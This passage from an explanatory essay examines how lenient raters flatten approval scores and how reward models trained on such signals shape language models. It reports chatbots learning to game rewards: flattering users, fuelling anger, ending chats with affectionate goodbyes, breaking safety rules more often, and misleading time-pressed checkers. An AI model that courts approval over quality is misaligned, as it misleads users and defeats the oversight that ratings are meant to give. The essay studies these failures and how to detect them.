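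Suppose that 80% of items are good. The attentive rater then approves 80% of items overall, so her judgements have an entropy of 0.72 bits. Because she makes mistakes, 0.37 bits of that uncertainty would remain even if we knew each item's quality. The difference, about 0.35 bits, is the information each of her judgements contains about quality. The agreeable rater approves 98.2% of items, for an entropy of 0.13 bits, of which 0.122 bits remain when we know the quality. Each of her judgements contains about 0.008 bits of information about quality. More than 40 of her judgements are needed to match one from the attentive rater, which is close to the ratio between the sample sizes.

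Before anyone rates an item, there is an 80% chance that it is good. A thumbs up from the attentive rater raises this to 95%, while one from the agreeable rater raises it only to 80.7%. Her rare thumbs down is more useful, but it is easy to overrate because she is so generous. She rejects only 1% of good items, but most items are good, so these mistakes make up 44% of her rejections.

Even a perfect rater conveys little information per judgement when almost all the items are good. If 97% are good, the rater approves 97% and conveys an average of 0.19 bits per judgement. No rater could convey more, because the uncertainty about whether an item is good is only 0.19 bits.

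### When J is zero

Suppose a rater approves 97% of good answers and 97% of bad ones. J is then zero, so the approval score reduces to f, and both chatbots score 97% however good or bad they are. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that if a test is equally likely to come back positive for healthy and sick people, the share of positive results doesn't depend on how many people are sick.

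Collecting more ratings doesn't help when a rater approves 97% of answers regardless of which chatbot wrote them. A million judgements would measure that approval rate very precisely but give no information about the chatbots. The ratings can also mislead, because when two versions don't differ, a test at the 5% level still gives a false positive one time in twenty. A company that compared 40 pairs of versions with such raters would get about two winners by chance.

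If J is above zero, however small, and the raters treat the candidates alike, enough judgements will put the candidates in the right order. Correcting a weak score for the raters' error rates can also recover the true size of the gap, but it magnifies the noise too, so it doesn't always repair the score. In the formula that Edwards and colleagues give for a test with known error rates, the variance of the corrected share is the variance of the observed share divided by J². For the agreeable rater, this multiplies the variance by 625.

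### Stars that pile up at the top

A scale with more levels can carry more information, because a rater can use it to separate excellent work from good work. A scale from zero to five has six levels and can convey up to 2.58 bits per rating, but only if raters use all six equally often, which they rarely do.

In summer 2018, the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied ran an experiment in which some employers answered an extra private question, rating the freelancer from zero to five. Garg and Johari, who helped design the experiment, report that 80.6% of these ratings were fives. Even if employers had spread the rest evenly over the other five levels, the entropy would have been only 1.16 bits, less than half the maximum for the scale.

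Employers used the scale as though it had two levels. Those who gave anything below a five almost never hired the freelancer again during the experiment. Garg and Johari looked for the best way to turn these ratings into a ranking and found that only the frequency of fives distinguished one freelancer from another. The share of fives was in effect an approval score, so the J formula applies to it as it does to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

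This is a *ceiling effect*. When adequate work already earns the top mark, outstanding work can't score higher. The experiment suggests that the ceiling hid real differences among the freelancers with fives. Employers who gave a five rehired the freelancer 1.18 times as often as average. Other employers answered in words, and those who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired" rehired 1.56 times as often as average. Employers could apparently tell the best freelancers from the acceptable ones, but the numerical scale had no score above five to show the difference.

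Readers can't recover the information lost at the top of the scale, even if they know that scores are inflated. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) proves this in a model where sellers can pay to raise their displayed rating and the platform gives a bonus to those at the top. The inflation there comes from sellers' manipulation rather than raters' generosity, but it has a similar effect on information. As the bonus grows, nearly every seller displays the top score. Buyers understand this and correctly trust a perfect score no more than they would trust a seller picked at random, but they still can't tell which perfect scores are honest.

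In Nguyen's model, when the bonus is large enough, sellers either keep their honest rating or raise it to 5.0, so nobody who deserves less than 4.9 displays a 4.9. A 4.9 therefore stays accurate and can become more credible than a 5.0, but it helps buyers little because hardly any sellers have one.

Nguyen's proof also shows why analysis can't recover the information such a score has lost. With a larger bonus, the ratings look as if someone had taken the earlier ones and replaced some of the lower marks with the top mark, choosing at random among sellers with the same mark. Anyone with the earlier ratings could make this change, but nobody can reverse it, so the later ratings can't be more useful than the earlier ones for any decision a buyer has to make. The nine raters in ten who approve everything unread have the same effect on the attentive rater's judgements.

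### Comparisons cannot all be positive

When raters choose between two answers, generosity has nowhere to go. Every win for one candidate is a loss for another, so the average win rate is 50% whether the raters are strict or kind. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, make this precise. In their account, each answer has a true value r, and a rater sees it with some personal bias b. She chooses answer 1 if

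r₁ + b₁ > r₂ + b₂

A rater who is equally generous to both answers adds the same amount to each side, and her choice doesn't change.

Asking raters to compare answers doesn't ensure that they read them. A rater who sees no difference, or hasn't looked, will call a tie if the form allows it. Otherwise, she might pick at random, always click on the left, or prefer the longer answer. Rubber-stamping in pairwise data looks like indifference between the candidates rather than approval of all of them.

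The running example shows how much of the difference gets through. Suppose a rater sees one answer from A and one from B, and let k be the probability that she picks the good answer when the other is bad, minus the probability that she picks the bad one. If both answers are good or both are bad, she is equally likely to pick either. Then

B's win rate − A's win rate = k × gap in quality

So k scales the gap between the chatbots in comparisons, as J does in approval scores. A rater who always picks the good answer over the bad one has a k of 1, and B wins 60% of the comparisons. B doesn't win more often, despite being much better, because 66% of the pairs contain two good answers or two bad ones if the quality of one chatbot's answer is unrelated to the quality of the other's. If k is 0.04, B wins 50.4%. A company could easily conclude from that result that the chatbots are equally good, just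 as it could conclude from approval scores of 97.8% and 98.6% that both are excellent. A reward model trained on these choices would give both chatbots' answers nearly the same reward.

High entropy doesn't show that ratings measure quality. A choice between two answers that goes each way half the time has one bit of entropy, far more than a rating that is positive 97% of the time. This is true even if raters choose only by which side of the screen an answer is on.

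A preference for one side is the easiest of raters' fallback habits to neutralise. If the company randomly decides which chatbot, A or B, appears on the left for each comparison, a rater who always clicks left gives each about half her votes, which adds noise but doesn't favour either. If B always appeared on the left, she would give it every vote. A preference for long answers is harder to neutralise because changing an answer's position doesn't change its length. If A's answer is longer in 70% of the pairs, a rater who always picks the longer answer gives A a 70% win rate, even if A is much worse.

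*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), a benchmark for AI video generators, used forced choices. Seven people watched pairs of videos in random left-right order and said which was better, and whether it was much, clearly or slightly better. They could not call a tie. On average, two people agreed on 66.9% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. One annotator chose "much better" in only 5.2% of votes and another in 62.6%. This difference had no effect on the ranking, which used only which video each vote favored, but a similar difference might have distorted results based on absolute scores.

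### Leniency that does no harm

The benchmark suggests that a generous judge can still be a good one. Inbasekar and colleagues also had two AI models, Gemini and Claude, mark the same 120 videos from one to five on a long list of questions. Gemini's scores were about a point higher on average. For example, it gave the best of the six video generators 4.28, while Claude gave that generator 3.25. But when the researchers ranked the generators by which one scored higher on each prompt, both judges' scores produced the same order.

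Gemini, the generous judge, also separated the generators better. On the researchers' rating scale, the gap between the top and middle groups was 87 points with Gemini as the judge and only 24 with Claude. This evidence is limited, since there were only six generators and some were obviously better than others, but it does show that a strict judge doesn't necessarily distinguish better between generators.

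If a judge is equally lenient about everything, like a teacher who adds ten points to every essay, the scores lose no information as long as the scale has no upper limit. Leniency therefore reduces information only in combination with something else, such as a maximum score.

One possibility is a ceiling. If a judge adds one point to work that deserves 2, 3, 4 and 5 but the scale stops at 5, the marks come out as 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the best two can no longer be told apart. A thumbs-up button has only two levels, so it takes much less leniency to hide differences. Suppose a rater's impressions of good answers average two points higher than her impressions of bad ones, and both sets of impressions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. If she approves everything above the midpoint between the two averages, she approves 84% of good answers and 16% of bad ones, so J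 is 0.68. If she lowers her bar, she can still distinguish good answers from bad ones equally well, but J falls to 0.48 when she lowers it by one point, 0.16 by two and 0.02 by three.

The marks in *WORLDJEN* show some signs of a ceiling effect too. The two judges disagreed most on qualities where Gemini gave nearly everything high marks, such as scene consistency, and least on realistic physics, where both gave low marks. On composition and framing, where Gemini's averages ran from 4.11 to 4.74, their rankings of the generators were almost unrelated. But they largely agreed on colour harmony, where Gemini's averages were even higher, so the ceiling can't fully explain their disagreement.

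Leniency also does harm when it makes a judge less sensitive, shrinking the differences between candidates' scores but not the noise. A narrow range of scores isn't enough to show this, because dividing every score by ten would shrink the differences and the noise equally and leave the ranking just as reliable. Inbasekar and colleagues tested an older set of automatic measures, VBench, on the same generators. On several qualities, all six generators scored within about 0.03 of each other on a scale from zero to one, and VBench's overall ranking put only 11 of the 15 pairs in the same order as the human votes. The researchers suggest that the scores were so close that small fluctuations decided the order. This is plausible, but VBench may also have been measuring the wrong things.

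The third danger is leniency that benefits some candidates more than others. If Gemini had marked only the worst video generator and Claude only the best, the worst would have scored 3.74 and the best 3.25. Gemini's extra point cancels out when it marks every generator, but when the two judges divide the work, that point is larger than the entire difference in quality between the best and the worst.

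A single rater can also be more lenient with one candidate than with another. Collot and colleagues warn that their formula assumes the same error rates for every model, and that AI judges sometimes favour responses from models related to themselves. A score is especially vulnerable to this bias when J is low. If the agreeable rater approved 98% of A's bad answers instead of 95%, A would score 98.7% and overtake B. The attentive rater would have to approve more than 70% of A's bad answers, instead of 20%, for A to overtake B.

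## What happens when a model is trained on the flattened score

A flattened score does more harm in training than in the example, where the two chatbots stay the same however people rate them, because training changes a model in response to its scores. If good and bad answers earn almost the same reward, the model has little to learn from and improves slowly. If the small remaining differences in reward depend more on charm than on quality, training makes the model more charming.

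### Groups that win unanimous approval

A popular way to train language models is *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and each answer gets a reward from a program, a reward model or, in principle, a person. GRPO then compares each answer with the average of its own group. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, write the result, called the answer's *advantage*, as

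advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a thumbs up counts as 1 and a thumbs down as 0. If all eight answers get a thumbs up, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the ratings don't change the model. The advantages are also zero if all eight get a thumbs down. Bay and Yearick (2026) call a group with identical ratings *silent* in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

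It is easy to work out how often this happens. If each of G answers wins approval with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them win it is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G. The chance that none do is (1 − p)^G. A group can't be both, so

silent-group rate = p^G + (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, the two raters from the example produce these rates:

| Rater | Chatbot | Approval score | Silent groups |
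|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | A | 72.5% | 8% |
| Attentive | B | 87.5% | 34% |
| Agreeable | A | 97.8% | 84% |
| Agreeable | B | 98.6% | 89% |

Real ratings will usually violate the independence assumption in ways that make more groups silent. Some prompts are easier than others. If raters approved every answer to half of the prompts and 45% of answers to the rest, the average would still be 72.5%, but about half of the groups would be silent instead of 8%. Raters differ too. In the earlier pool, nine raters in ten approve everything unread and the tenth is attentive. With that pool, 80% of groups are silent if a different rater, picked at random, judges each of A's answers, and 91% are silent if one rater judges the whole group.

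Silent groups are common even when raters are not generous. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that a small language model had attempted 64 times each, and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. When they drew groups from the recorded attempts instead, they got 43%. Yu and colleagues logged a GRPO run on mathematics problems in which 59% of 16,882 training steps produced groups with identical rewards, with the share rising from 54% early in the run to 62% near the end.

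In both cases an automatic checker marked the answers right or wrong, so these figures don't measure how people rate. Skipping a group also does less harm with a checker, because a model that gets all eight answers to a sum right can already do the sum. But when the agreeable rater approves eight of A's answers, the group contains at least one bad answer 94% of the time, and more than two on average. Training still skips the group, so the bad answers go uncorrected.

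A developer can discard silent groups and sample new ones, as the DAPO method does. With the agreeable rater and chatbot A, this takes about six groups of ratings for every usable one. Larger groups also help, but with 64 answers per prompt, 24% of groups would still be silent.

The groups that do produce an update aren't very helpful either. Most contain seven approvals and one rejection, which gives each approved answer an advantage of 0.38 and the rejected one an advantage of −2.65. A single rejection therefore has a large effect, but when the agreeable rater rejects one of A's answers, that answer is good about a third of the time.

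### Why low variance slows learning

People rarely rate answers while training runs. Instead, a reward model predicts their approval. Its predictions are fractions that seldom tie, so training depends on how far apart the rewards are.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a theorem about this. Their measure is the *reward variance*, which is how much the rewards vary among the answers a model is likely to give to a prompt. However accurately the reward model ranks answers, the time that training needs to raise quality by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

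1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

The variance here is the average over the training prompts when training begins. Training moves the model in whatever direction raises the expected reward fastest. When the variance is low, the slope is shallow in every direction, so progress starts slowly. Razin and colleagues show that the slope also changes slowly when variance is low, so the model can't quickly reach steeper ground, where it would improve faster.

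The running example shows how large the effect might be. A reward model that had learned the agreeable rater's habits perfectly would give good answers 0.99 and bad ones 0.95. Over chatbot A's answers the variance would be

J² × q(1 − q) = 0.04² × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.00034

where q is again the share of good answers. For the attentive rater it would be about 0.118, which is 350 times larger. If nothing else changed, the theorem's minimum training time would be about seven times longer with the agreeable rater. The actual slowdown would be worse. The slope shrinks in proportion to J, so it is about 19 times shallower and simple training without any rescaling would take about 19 times as long.

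Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models. They treated the scores of another, high-quality reward model as the true quality of the answers. They also built an artificial reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly but compressed the differences between them. All the rewards were on a common scale.

The compressed reward model had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance (0.11). It improved the language model's true score much more slowly than reward models that had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59–66% of the language model's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers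 built to make the point, so they don't show that accuracy is generally useless. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gains best, with a correlation of 0.94.

For the first couple of passes, training on some of the inaccurate reward models worked better than training on the true score. But with longer training, the true score stopped rising sooner under the inaccurate reward models, and it could start to fall.

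High variance in the reward makes a model learn quickly, even if the reward is inaccurate. In a separate test with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and those gains didn't carry over to the true score.

Low variance also matters less for some methods, such as *best-of-N sampling*, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards affects which answer it keeps, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however close together its scores are.

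### Rescaling the score enlarges the noise

If the agreeable rater's rewards are 19 times too close together, a developer could try to correct this by multiplying them by 19. GRPO does something similar automatically when it divides by the group's standard deviation. A group with four rewards of 0.99 and four of 0.95 yields advantages of 1 and −1. So does a group with four rewards of 0.9701 and four of 0.9699, provided δ is much smaller than 0.0002.

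This is a problem because reward models make errors. A reward model computes its score from every word of an answer, so swapping one word for a synonym can change the score slightly. Suppose these accidental differences have a standard deviation of 0.02. They would account for about 0.3% of the variance in rewards from a reward model trained on the attentive rater's judgements of A, and 54% from one trained on the agreeable rater's. Quality would account for the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both sets of rewards the same spread, so more than half of the variation used for training in the second case is noise.

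The 0.02 is invented, and the damage in a real system depends on how noisy its reward model is. But the formula implies that the less raters distinguish between responses, the more GRPO magnifies whatever else affects the reward.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the group's standard deviation. One of these, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the group average, so nearly tied scores produce very small updates. This avoids amplifying noise in the scores, but the model learns slowly.

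Meta avoids some of the problem by favoring prompts for which the reward model's scores vary widely across the model's answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used this approach to train chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta had found that selecting the prompts with the lowest average scores didn't reliably find the difficult ones. Longer conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty, and role-playing and romantic prompts were over-represented by a factor of four.

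### When flattery is cheaper than quality

Random errors favour a good answer as often as a bad one, so they tend to cancel out over thousands of groups, but a consistent preference accumulates. If raters are slightly more likely to approve cheerful answers, nearly every group pushes the model towards cheerfulness.

J determines how far such a preference can pull a model away from quality. If a change in style makes ten more answers in a hundred bad, the attentive rater's approval falls by 7.5 percentage points, so the rater's liking for the style must add more than that for approval to rise overall. With the agreeable rater, it only has to add more than 0.4 points.

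Suppose training produces a third chatbot, C, which flatters its users. Only 60% of its answers are good, but the agreeable rater approves 99% of its answers, good and bad alike. C therefore beats B, which scores 98.6%, even though C gives four times as many bad answers. Even if all of B's answers were good, the agreeable rater would approve 99% of them, and B would only tie with C.

The attentive rater would be much harder to win over, because C would have to get her to approve more than 76% of its bad answers. A low J is a bigger problem in training than in a comparison of two fixed chatbots, where neither may be especially good at pleasing people. Training tries many small changes in behaviour and keeps the ones that raise the reward, so it is likely to find an easy way to please raters if one exists.

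The raters' error rates can also change as the model does. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported an early example. After ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people checking the model's answers under time pressure accepted wrong answers more often than before. The models in that study are now old, but the result shows why a J measured before training may be too high afterwards.

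### Hearts for saying goodbye

The clearest public account of training on user approval comes from Meta. Users of its AI chatbot can press and hold a message to react with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one.

This is nearly the opposite of a flattened score, because users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand. The reward model could also tell messages with hearts from those without, scoring the one with a heart higher in about 85% of pairs. The study therefore shows what happens when a score separates answers by something other than quality, but it can't show learning stall because raters approve everything.

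Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot, each on a weighted combination of rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N sampling. Even tiny differences in predicted hearts could therefore decide which answer was chosen.

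Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, assuming that all prompts are independent, but one user may have sent many of them. Accounting for this would widen the interval, perhaps enough to include zero.

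Han and colleagues found that the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16% with the largest weight on hearts. Both versions trained on hearts also broke safety rules somewhat more often when given prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. These results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the chatbot maintained its helpfulness and safety while hearts increased. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, so it too is only an indirect measure of usefulness. But it was the company's main one, and it fell further as the weight on hearts increased.

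Most visibly, answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot also started ending conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and each time the chatbot wished them well and said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

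The habit came from the training data. People often leave a heart when they have got what they wanted and are about to go, and the last message in such a conversation tends to be a farewell. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The reward model couldn't distinguish this correlation from approval of the goodbye itself, so the chatbot learned to produce goodbyes.

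The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. The researchers tried removing such examples from its training data, but this made little difference. They relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Still, the reward model predicted approval very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rate that Meta measured among users. Someone who checked only those predictions would have found almost nothing wrong with the model.

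### What a thumbs up responds to

Over 15 versions of Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues experimented with reward models that predicted thumbs up, thumbs down, hearts, written feedback, and whether the user would keep chatting. The researchers concluded that four biases made such models unsuitable as a direct training reward.

*Delayed feedback* means that users tend to give the thumbs up to a chatbot's concrete answer and not to the useful clarifying question before it, so the reward model learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. *Ending bias*, which explains the goodbyes, means that users tend to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varies between uses of the chatbot, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict approval from the type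 of conversation alone. The user's mood earlier in the conversation can also affect the reward model's score more than the latest reply does.

GRPO should cancel some of these biases but not others. All the answers in a group continue the same conversation, so a bonus for romantic role-play or for a user who was already happy raises every reward equally and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. A bonus for long answers or farewells remains, because answers in the same group can differ in length and in whether they say goodbye. Even a bias that cancels can do harm, because a reward model that predicts approval mainly from the conversation will give all the answers to it nearly the same score, which brings back the problem of low variance.

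Nie and colleagues also describe a version that went wrong. Their main reward model, trained on annotators' choices between answers, normally scored a new version's answers higher than the old version's 50–65% of the time on prompts from real users. For version 12 the figure jumped to 70.7%, which looked like a great success. When Meta tested version 12 on users, the share of people engaging with the characters on a given day hardly changed, and the amount of engagement among those people fell by 2.9%. On prompts from internal testing, the reward model scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. Its use of emoji had also risen sharply.

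Meta attributes the failure to overfitting. Training had pushed the chatbot towards unusual answers for which the reward model's scores were unreliable. The company now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. It also cites version 12 as a reason not to train directly on predicted thumbs and similar signals, which it uses only to help choose examples for the model to imitate. But the failure is limited evidence against thumbs, because annotators' preferences were the main reward. The user test also measured engagement, which isn't the same as quality, so it showed that the reward model failed to predict what Meta wanted, but not necessarily that the answers were worse.

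Some bad habits do not come from the reward. In one experiment, the team hid all emoji from the reward model, so that using them could not affect the score. The average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Language models tend to copy the style of the conversation so far, and these conversations already contained emoji.

Penalising a habit may only replace it with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for long answers from the reward. The answers got shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its results on multiple-choice questions didn't change. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy didn't change, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and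 colleagues argue that features such as length and confidence tend to occur together in answers that reward models score highly, so a model that can no longer gain reward from one will rely more on the other. If Meta had simply penalised the word "bye", its chatbot might have started to sound affectionate in some other way.

### The update that users liked

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 brought these problems into a widely used product. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations.

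Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The resulting model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with the same update minus the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward contributed. The explanation fits Meta's results, in which a modest weight on hearts was enough to change the chatbot's tone.

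The decision to release the model is better documented. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in its A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company hadn't asked the experts to look for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' concerns and released the model.

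The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because it relied on users' approval, and training had already rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs up. If the model had learned to win approval without deserving it, the test would still have shown a success. The experts' impressions were vague and came from only a few people, but they didn't depend on users' approval.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and said it would hold back future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B tests looked good.

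## Warning signs in the ratings themselves

Most companies that use approval scores already have records of who rated what, how long it took and what happened afterwards. Checking these records takes little work and can show which ratings need a closer look. It can't prove that raters have stopped telling good work from bad, because every warning sign also has an innocent explanation.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer can tell good items from bad. Three different reviewers could each approve 97% of items: a perfect reviewer when 97% of the items are good, one who approves 97% of items at random, and one who approves every good item and 70% of the bad ones when 90% of the items are good. Their Youden's indices (the share of good items approved minus the share of bad items approved) are 1, 0 and 0.3.

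The approval rate becomes informative when combined with even a rough independent estimate of quality. Suppose experts check a small sample of a chatbot's answers and conclude that no more than 80% are good. Raters who approve 97% overall must then be approving at least 85% of the bad answers, even if they approve every good one, so their J can't be higher than 0.15.

### Scores that rise or bunch together

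Without such an estimate, the change in the share of top scores over time is the easiest thing to check. A steady rise may mean that standards are slipping, but the candidates may also have improved, or dissatisfied users may have left. Following the same raters on the same kind of task helps distinguish these causes, as does checking when the rise began. A jump suggests better answers if it came on the day a new model launched, or an effect of the rating form if it came on the day the form changed. Where raters also write comments, a company can compare them with the scores, as Filippas and colleagues did for freelancers.

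The differences between candidates should also be larger than chance would produce. Suppose a company collects 1,000 thumbs for each of ten model versions, and average approval is 97%. The standard error of each score is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000), or about 0.54 percentage points. Ten identical versions would typically show a gap of about 1.7 points between the highest and lowest scores, so a gap of that size is no evidence that any version is better. *Separation reliability* expresses the same comparison as a single number:

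reliability = (observed variance − noise variance) / observed variance

If the ten scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, reliability is a little over one half, and chance accounts for the rest of the variation. If reliability is near zero, the ranking is almost random.

A narrow spread may simply mean that the candidates are alike. In *WORLDJEN*, the AI judge Gemini gave all six video generators between 4.59 and 4.86 out of five for colour harmony, and Inbasekar and colleagues suggest that current generators have largely converged on aesthetic quality. The same judge's averages for human fidelity ran from 2.94 to 4.15, so it could tell the generators apart on other qualities. This makes it more plausible that their colour harmony is similar, although scores this close to the maximum may also hide differences.

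The standard error also leaves out noise from the choice of raters. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared how crowdworkers and screened experts ranked six language models after judging the same 10,461 pairs of answers. The rankings were identical, but changing the group of raters shifted the models' win rates by a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. Two of the models were 0.8 points apart, and Jha calculates that they had a 38% chance of trading places. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance that at least one would change rank is 86%. These probabilities are rough because they are based on the shifts of six models, but if a company's best two candidates are a point apart, different raters might reverse their order.

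### One rater's record

If the records identify raters, the company can compare their approval rates. Suppose it assigns items at random and average approval is 97%. A rater who approves all 50 of their items is unremarkable, since that would happen by chance 22% of the time. Approving all of 200 items would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time, but a company with 400 raters should still expect about one such record.

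Companies rarely assign items at random, so a rater may approve more because she gets easier cases. She may also use the scale differently. The *WORLDJEN* annotator who almost never chose "much better" still agreed with one colleague 76% of the time, well above the study's average. An ordinary approval rate isn't reassuring either, because a rater who approves 97% of items at random looks normal. It is more useful to check whether the same person rejects more in other tasks, as Anthropic did with plans and permission prompts.

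Long runs of identical answers can be a warning sign, but a high approval rate produces them naturally. At 97% approval, most raters who judge 1,000 items will approve 100 in a row at some point, but only about one in 400 will approve 300 in a row. Shorter runs are suspicious in comparisons where the company randomly decides which answer appears on the left. In 1,000 such comparisons, only about one honest rater in a thousand would pick the same side 20 times in a row. These figures assume that items arrive in random order. If easy items arrive together, an attentive rater should produce long runs of approval, so the company should check how other people rated the same batch.

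The time a rater spends on each answer is stronger evidence of careless rating. Careful readers spend longer on longer answers, so the company should check how steeply a rater's time rises with length. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word answer takes two and a half minutes to read. A rater who approves 50-word and 600-word answers after eight seconds each probably isn't reading the long ones. This check should include only approvals, since one glaring mistake can justify a quick rejection.

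A rater may also approve quickly for innocent reasons, such as having read the answer earlier or run the code in another window before the clock started. A long time doesn't prove care, because people leave tabs open. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, workers given suggested labels took longer and still drifted towards the suggestions. A minimum time can also make hasty raters harder to spot. Inbasekar and colleagues introduced this problem when they prevented hasty votes by locking the voting buttons until both videos had played for ten seconds.

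### Agreement between raters

Companies often report how frequently two raters agree on the same items, but raters who approve nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. If two raters each approve 97% of items at random, they both approve 94.1% and both reject 0.1%, so they agree on 94.2%.

Statisticians try to correct for this with the formula

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

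The two most common versions define chance agreement differently. *Cohen's kappa* uses the agreement expected if two people with these approval rates rated at random. Here that is 94.2%, which equals the raters' actual agreement, so kappa is 0. *Gwet's AC1* uses 2π(1 − π), where π is the average approval rate. This value shrinks as ratings become more lopsided. Here it is 5.8%, which gives an AC1 of 0.94.

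The table shows how misleading a high figure can be. It pairs the attentive rater from the running example, who approves 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, with a second rater who has the same approval rates, assuming that they make their mistakes independently.

| Pair of raters | Good items | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 97% at random | any share | 94% | 0 | 0.94 |
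| Attentive | 97% | 90% | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Attentive | 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The pair who never read anything scored higher than the attentive pair on both agreement and AC1. Kappa correctly ranks the attentive pair higher, but their kappa falls from 0.58 to 0.24 only because bad items become rarer.

For this reason, some researchers have stopped using kappa on lopsided data. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 to measure agreement on which research papers to include in a review. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI judges, reports AC1 and raw agreement but not kappa. They are right that a low kappa doesn't show that raters are careless, but anyone who looks only at AC1 would miss the random raters that kappa would have exposed.

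The choice of agreement statistic can change how a result is described. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, one rater agreed with a senior rater on 91.2% of decisions. On a widely used set of labels, the kappa of 0.63 counts as "substantial" agreement and the AC1 of 0.885 as "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that those labels were meant for kappa and that applying them to AC1 is inappropriate.

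A company can learn more by taking the items one rater rejected and counting how many the other rejected too. For the random pair this is 3%, the same as their overall rejection rate. For the attentive pair it is 30% when 97% of items are good. This requires at least a few hundred shared items, because rejections are rare. Even strong agreement on rejections doesn't prove that the raters were careful, since two people who both reject short answers without reading them will agree very well. Collot and colleagues point out that agreement measures whether raters are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct.

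### Asking the same person twice

A rater who judges the same item again after a few days, without seeing her first answer, should usually give the same answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with people who compared two chatbot responses to questions they had asked earlier. One of the responses drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response in 51 (68%).

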